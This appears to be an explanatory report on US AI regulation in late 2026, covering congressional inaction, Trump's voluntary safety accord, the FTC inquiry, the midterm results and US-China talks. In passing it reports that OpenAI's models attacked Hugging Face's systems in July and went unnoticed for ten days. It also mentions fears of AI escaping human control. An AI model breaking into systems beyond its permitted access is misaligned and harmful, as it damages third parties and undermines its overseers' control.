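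In the posts, Trump presented himself as the control on AI and gave his action against Anthropic as an example. That fits the theory that he disliked AI bills mainly because Congress would be limiting AI companies, and objected much less to limiting them himself. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger was a hoax, since a harmless technology would not need a control. He may have meant only that predictions of human extinction were a hoax. In July he had told CNBC that some guard rails were necessary, so he had become more dismissive of the risks.

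Trump's argument about China was weaker than usual. According to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026), he claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had just ruled out any obstacles to AI there, but he did not say where Xi had done so. The general worry is reasonable, and Amodei shared it, accepting that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

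On 19 September Trump promised to create an "AI Force" and appoint a new AI czar. He blamed Democrats for public concern about data centers and AI risk, and pledged that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

### Why the House did not vote

The House was due to leave at the end of the week of Trump's posts and return in November, after the elections. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. They acknowledged that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but wrote, "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group had grown to 107 by 17 September, about half of the chamber's Democrats. Johnson did not delay the recess, and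 *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House went home early.

Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Scheduling a vote was largely up to Johnson.

It is doubtful whether the FRONTIER Act was among the 11. The article's summary mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements for developers of advanced AI, which fits the FRONTIER Act well. But LegiScan lists no action on the bill after its referral to two committees on 23 July, and Congress is usually in recess in August. If LegiScan's record is complete, the bill still needed a committee's approval before Johnson could put it on the ordinary schedule.

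The shortage of time only partly explains the lack of a vote. On 16 September, the House found time to pass a bill on data centers' electricity use. It would require state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need, but regulators could reject the idea. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only AI-related action that Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

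House leaders were evidently willing to hold a vote on legislation about electricity costs, which worried voters in both parties. That legislation imposed no safety duties on AI developers. A vote on frontier models would have been much riskier for House leaders. Johnson and Vice President JD Vance had publicly backed Trump's attack on the safety warnings. If Johnson had brought up a safety bill that week, he would have contradicted the president, divided his own members and given Democrats a victory less than two months before an election in which he could lose his majority.

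The dispute over state laws also continued. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. California's new laws might survive that, because certifying an auditor is different from requiring a company to hire one. Still, every state law on auditing gave companies another reason to want preemption and Democrats from that state another reason to be wary of it.

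### Blocked bills in the Senate

The Senate stayed in session longer but made no more progress. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a kill switch bill on 16 September. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill. None of the three proposals had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The proposals differed enough that a senator who wanted companies to be able to switch off a dangerous system could easily oppose a ban on building one.

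Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which lets it pass without a debate or a recorded vote unless a single senator objects. The blocked attempts therefore show that some Republicans opposed the bills or the shortcut, but not how a full vote would have gone.

McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that more lawmakers were now willing to regulate AI, though he did not expect quick results. According to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers, and some were meant to help the industry grow. With so many bills, a member could sponsor one and campaign on it without having to settle the arguments about preemption or penalties.

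### What voters thought

A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, days after Trump's posts, found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, reports these figures without the exact wording of the questions or the results by party.

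Neither finding measures support for a particular law, since a person can distrust AI companies and trust Congress even less. The gap between the two results also suggests that many people wanted AI to be made safer without being delayed, which is roughly what an audit requirement is meant to achieve. The Future of Life Institute's poll in May had found broad Republican support for testing models before release, but the two polls asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether Republicans changed their minds after Trump called the danger a hoax.

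The 55 percent result is still awkward for Trump, who had called people with that opinion a negative force. ABC News described AI as a political liability for him. On 29 September, reporters asked whether his support for data centers could hurt Republicans in November. He replied that tech companies would work to make communities "happy" about the construction.

### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a one-page agreement on AI safety at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. They also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking into other people's, which had been the problem in July.

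Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a company that broke its promises would face no fine under it. Trump said he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", which Basu reads as leaving room for a tougher federal system if one proves necessary, but the phrase is too vague to count as a request to Congress. On the same day, Trump did ask Congress to write the term "super intelligence" into law, having just ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

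The accord makes the August remark harder to defend as a criticism of audits. Outside audits are central to the FRONTIER Act, and Trump was now asking the largest companies to accept them. An audit costs about the same whether a statute or a promise to the president requires it. But he avoided the parts of the bill that give an audit legal force, such as daily fines, published findings and minimum standards from the Commerce Department. Those could hurt a company much more than an auditor's fee, so he could consistently support voluntary audits and still think Congress would go too far.

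The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing because they wanted to keep releases on schedule. This was a good example for critics of self-policing, since OpenAI was then under no outside pressure to heed the warnings and the accord added only a moral obligation.

### An AI dialogue with China

After a summit with China in September, the US government announced regular AI talks between the two countries and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Associated Press had written on 17 September that any AI agreements might be superficial but could lead to something larger.

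The dialogue gave the executives part of what they wanted. Amodei's third step was coordination with governments such as China's, and Altman had said the industry would need the government's help with international coordination. The dialogue also suited Trump, because he could begin it without a vote in Congress and it placed no duties on American companies.

It also weakened his main argument against rules at home. He had said for months that China had almost no controls on AI and would overtake the United States if Americans accepted any. If the two governments could agree on limits, American companies would lose much less by following them. A dialogue is far short of such an agreement, and Trump may have wanted only a channel to prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, though even that would make little sense if AI risks were entirely a hoax.

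The channel would also depend on what the US government knew. Federal law did not require AI companies to report incidents, and OpenAI had taken ten days to notice that its own models were attacking Hugging Face. Without a reporting duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, American officials might have to rely on companies to report incidents voluntarily before they could tell Beijing.

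## Trump, Congress and AI rules from October to December 2026

At the end of September, Trump was relying on the companies to supervise themselves under the accord they had just signed. Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election. On 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers from January. That made a vote on AI safety much more likely, but Trump could still veto whatever passed. None of the bills from June and July had become law by 5 December.

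### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Companies cannot introduce bills, so lobbyists often give a member of Congress a draft, hoping they will introduce it. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

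The draft would not require licenses for the outside evaluators who check AI developers, while the FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers for the largest developers. Without licensing, more people could do the work, but the draft would lack the act's main way of disciplining evaluators who are too lenient with a client.

The two bills also differ on how the government could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft would require officials to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has a similar test, but the secretary of commerce could suspend a model first, and up to 45 days could pass before a judge reviewed the evidence.

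The June export control order came without a hearing, which gave Anthropic an obvious reason to prefer a court. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but they would have to assess highly technical evidence in that time, probably over the objections of a company with billions of dollars at stake.

This part of the draft is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's proposal for an agency that could block a model's release. Anthropic may have decided that Congress would never pass anything so strong. Its critics could reasonably answer that a company worried about catastrophe should not start by proposing something weaker.

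The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had urged Congress in June not to block them. The company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Until then, it was unclear whether the draft would displace more state law than the FRONTIER Act.

Like the plans that leading developers published in the summer, the draft suggests that Anthropic could accept binding federal rules, at least if it wrote them itself.

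### The Federal Trade Commission investigates

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in the summer without waiting for Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of that inquiry. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

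The FTC was using a power Congress gave it in 1938 to police "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

A deception case would probably depend on what a company had promised. If a developer told customers that it monitored its models closely and then ran hacking tests without monitoring them, the FTC could argue that it had misled them. The FTC would have a harder time bringing a deception case against a developer that had promised nothing. An unfairness case over the July break-ins would also be difficult, because the direct victims were mostly other organizations, not people who had bought an AI product.

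WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. That advice applies to the September accord, which Trump had called "morally binding". If a company advertised its promises under the accord and broke them, the FTC might be able to treat the advertising as deceptive, even without a new statute.

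The FTC's power is still a poor substitute for a law on frontier models. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It more often negotiates an order, which can govern the company's conduct for 20 years, and seeks fines if the company violates it. An order binds only that company, so to make every large developer hire an auditor or report incidents, the FTC would have to write a general rule, which normally takes years and might not survive in court.

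Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The inquiry came from the FTC, whose Democratic members Trump had fired in 2025, and not from Congress, which he had accused of wanting to burden the industry. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law, and the FTC could close the inquiry without bringing a case.

### Democrats win both chambers

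Democrats took the House and the Senate from the Republicans on 3 November, as Miller (2026) reported in *Democrats win control of Congress in 2026 midterm elections*. They flipped more than 40 House seats, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats flip over 40 House seats*.

The table uses WilmerHale's seat counts, published on 17 November, which did not yet include a few races. The numbers of Republican votes needed assume that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together.

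| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 256 | 55 |
| Republicans | 169 | 44 |
| Seats missing from the count | 10 | 1 |
| Votes needed to end debate on most bills | No such rule | 60 |
| Republican votes needed to end debate | None | 4 or 5 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed to override a veto | 24 to 34 | 11 or 12 |

From January, House Democrats could pass an AI bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, Democrats would need only four or five Republicans to reach 60 votes, and several, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, had already shown an interest in AI rules. Overriding a veto would be harder, because it would take 11 or 12 Republican senators. A budget reconciliation bill would avoid the 60-vote requirement, but Trump could veto that too, and Senate rules exclude most provisions that are not about taxes or spending.

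The new majorities would also decide which bills got a vote. In September Speaker Mike Johnson had sent the House home without voting on safety rules for frontier models. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a leading supporter of preemption, would lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, where Warner's bill had been waiting since July. Republicans who privately favored AI rules could no longer rely on party leaders to prevent a vote on them.

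The majority party also controls subpoenas. During the summer, Democrats had asked OpenAI for the records of its models' attack on Hugging Face and asked the administration why it had restricted Anthropic, but neither had to answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs could compel companies and officials to produce documents or testify, though an administration can delay such demands for months in court.

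WilmerHale expected lawmakers to investigate the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, the military's use of AI and the way developers test their models before release. It also expected questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including their donations to Trump's White House ballroom project. CAISI, which had been renamed again and was now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was likely to face questions about its independence. Congress can investigate without Trump's signature, so its investigations may affect the companies sooner than any new law.

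The Democrats' Senate victory was not a clear mandate to regulate frontier models. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes it to voters' frustration with Trump. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), by Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But that answer doesn't distinguish voters who were angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills from voters who feared that AI would escape human control.

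According to WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The FRONTIER Act deals with none of these. Democrats who wanted to satisfy their voters might therefore start with other AI bills and leave catastrophic risk for later.

### A federal floor under state laws

Two weeks after the election, three House members proposed a different approach to the dispute over preemption. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

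The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. Maloy said it would also bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check what the companies do. The government could impose civil penalties and use emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. These provisions closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act.

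The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act treat the states differently. In July Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promoted the FRONTIER Act as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A federal floor sets minimum requirements for every developer and lets states demand more. For example, if federal law required an incident report within 72 hours, a state could require one within 24, which a federal ceiling would prohibit.

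Safety and consumer groups had already asked for a floor. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organizations urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government, not the companies. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge signed too, although it had endorsed the FRONTIER Act. It may have seen the bill as an acceptable compromise and the letter as a statement of what it preferred.

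A federal floor would cost companies more than a ceiling because they would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state rules, and a new state law could change their duties at any time. In practice, the strictest large state might set the standard for the whole country, as the R Street Institute had warned in the spring. The cost would depend mostly on how different the state laws became. The laws in California, New York and Illinois were so similar that one compliance team could handle all three, but legislators in other states might not copy them.

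Supporters like that the bill would let Congress start with modest rules without stopping states from responding to new dangers. Federal lawmakers rarely return to a subject quickly, so a weak federal law that blocked stricter state rules could last for many years. Maloy's support showed that some Republicans in Congress cared about the states' powers. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Earlier in the year, the White House had helped kill a transparency bill in Utah's legislature.

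A federal floor would make Trump less likely to sign the bill. He had been asking Congress since 2025 for one federal standard, and the SAFE AI Act would add federal duties while leaving state laws in place. Republican senators who might accept audits in return for preemption would also have less reason to vote for the bill. The sponsors could still negotiate because they had not written the final text. Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees. Without a final text, nobody could calculate the fines or say exactly which companies the bill would cover.

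### The argument over a Senate AI committee

Senate Democrats agreed that they should act quickly but had not agreed on how. On 20 November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described them as debating the best way to establish guardrails in the next Congress. The debate had become part of the contest for majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer of New York.

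John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates on 19 November to ask what they planned to do. He complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and suggested a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026).

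The Senate sets up select committees for particular subjects. It can create one by resolution, without the agreement of the House or the president, and the resolution sets the committee's powers. The Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the full Senate, while the Special Committee on Aging can hold hearings but cannot send bills. Hickenlooper wanted the AI committee to "complement" the existing ones, which leaves it unclear whether he wanted it to be able to send bills to the full Senate.

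The case for a new committee is that AI falls under several existing ones. Commerce handles technology companies, Armed Services handles weapons, Judiciary handles copyright and antitrust, and Intelligence handles much of the National Security Agency's work. A senator who wants one law on frontier models may have to satisfy all four chairs. But those chairs would probably resist giving up control, and a new committee would need months to hire staff. If it could not send bills to the floor, it might delay legislation by giving senators a reason to wait for its report.

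Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper on 23 November by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He wanted existing committees to oversee the AI industry in the meantime. Joint committees usually study a subject and hold hearings, and current joint committees do not normally send ordinary bills to the floor. Van Hollen seems to have expected the laws to come from the existing committees, since he also promised to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate.

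Van Hollen and Hickenlooper both went further than the FRONTIER Act in places. Van Hollen wanted to hold developers liable for their products and the risks they create, which the act leaves to existing law. He also wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, which the act already includes in some form. Hickenlooper asked the next leader to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human control.

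A broad version of that ban could hurt the leading companies far more than audits would. Amodei had said in September that AI systems were already helping to build their successors, and a company that had to stop using them for research would work much more slowly. A narrow version, limited to systems that improve themselves without human supervision, might change little at first. Either way, these ideas support Trump's August warning somewhat more than the July bills do, although neither senator had published a bill containing them.

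Hickok and Rotenberg cared more about whether the public could watch than about which committee did the work. In 2023, Schumer, then majority leader, organized off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg consider this a "consequential mistake" and told him so at the time. The meetings led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but no comprehensive law. Congress was about to investigate an administration that had kept its own framework for reviewing AI models private, and closed hearings would weaken Congress's criticism. Still, senators may speak more frankly in private, and some evidence about AI and national security has to stay secret.

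Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee would help position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". Republicans would be reluctant to join a committee with that purpose, and Democrats needed at least four Republicans to pass a law. The leadership contest was still unresolved on 30 November.

### Trump, Xi and "joint guardrails"

While Democrats planned for January, Trump raised the subject with China again. He met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" on AI were necessary, but he gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

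Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S. and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's term for AI.

The promise is so vague that leaving it out of the written statements matters. An officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target an AI system has chosen is still involved in the decision. Without a text, the two governments could understand the promise differently and both believe they were keeping it. President Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

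The military promise would not restrict what AI companies develop or sell to the public, but "joint guardrails" could restrict them if Trump meant limits on training or releasing powerful models. The September dialogue had created a channel for discussing AI incidents but set no such limits. If the two governments agreed on limits, Trump could ask American companies to follow them voluntarily, as he had with the September accord. He would almost certainly need Congress, which he had accused of wanting to regulate too much, to pass a law binding every developer.

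The phrase was still a change from September, when Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He may have been thinking only of weapons, or repeating a diplomatic formula that committed him to nothing. As of 5 December, he does not appear to have followed it by asking for binding domestic safety rules.

### The defense bill and the end of the session

The outgoing Congress had one more realistic chance to pass AI legislation, which was to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed this bill every year since the early 1960s, and members often add unrelated measures to it because it is almost certain to become law.

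The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was considering stricter export controls on AI chips as part of that bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). These controls would mainly restrict chipmakers such as Nvidia. They would place no safety duties on the companies that develop AI models, and could help American developers by making it harder for Chinese competitors to obtain computing power. Lawmakers sought Trump's approval, which shows how much influence he still had over AI legislation a month after his party's defeat.

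In November 2025, Trump suggested attaching a single federal AI standard to the defense bill. Republicans who wanted federal law to override state AI laws had good reason to try again in late 2026, because their majorities were about to end, but there is no clear evidence that the defense bill contained such a provision in early December.

A bill that has not become law expires when a Congress ends, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one. The old Congress was due to end on 3 January 2027. Unless it acted within a month, the FRONTIER Act, Warner's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act would expire without a vote in either chamber. New York's frontier AI law was due to take effect on 1 January.
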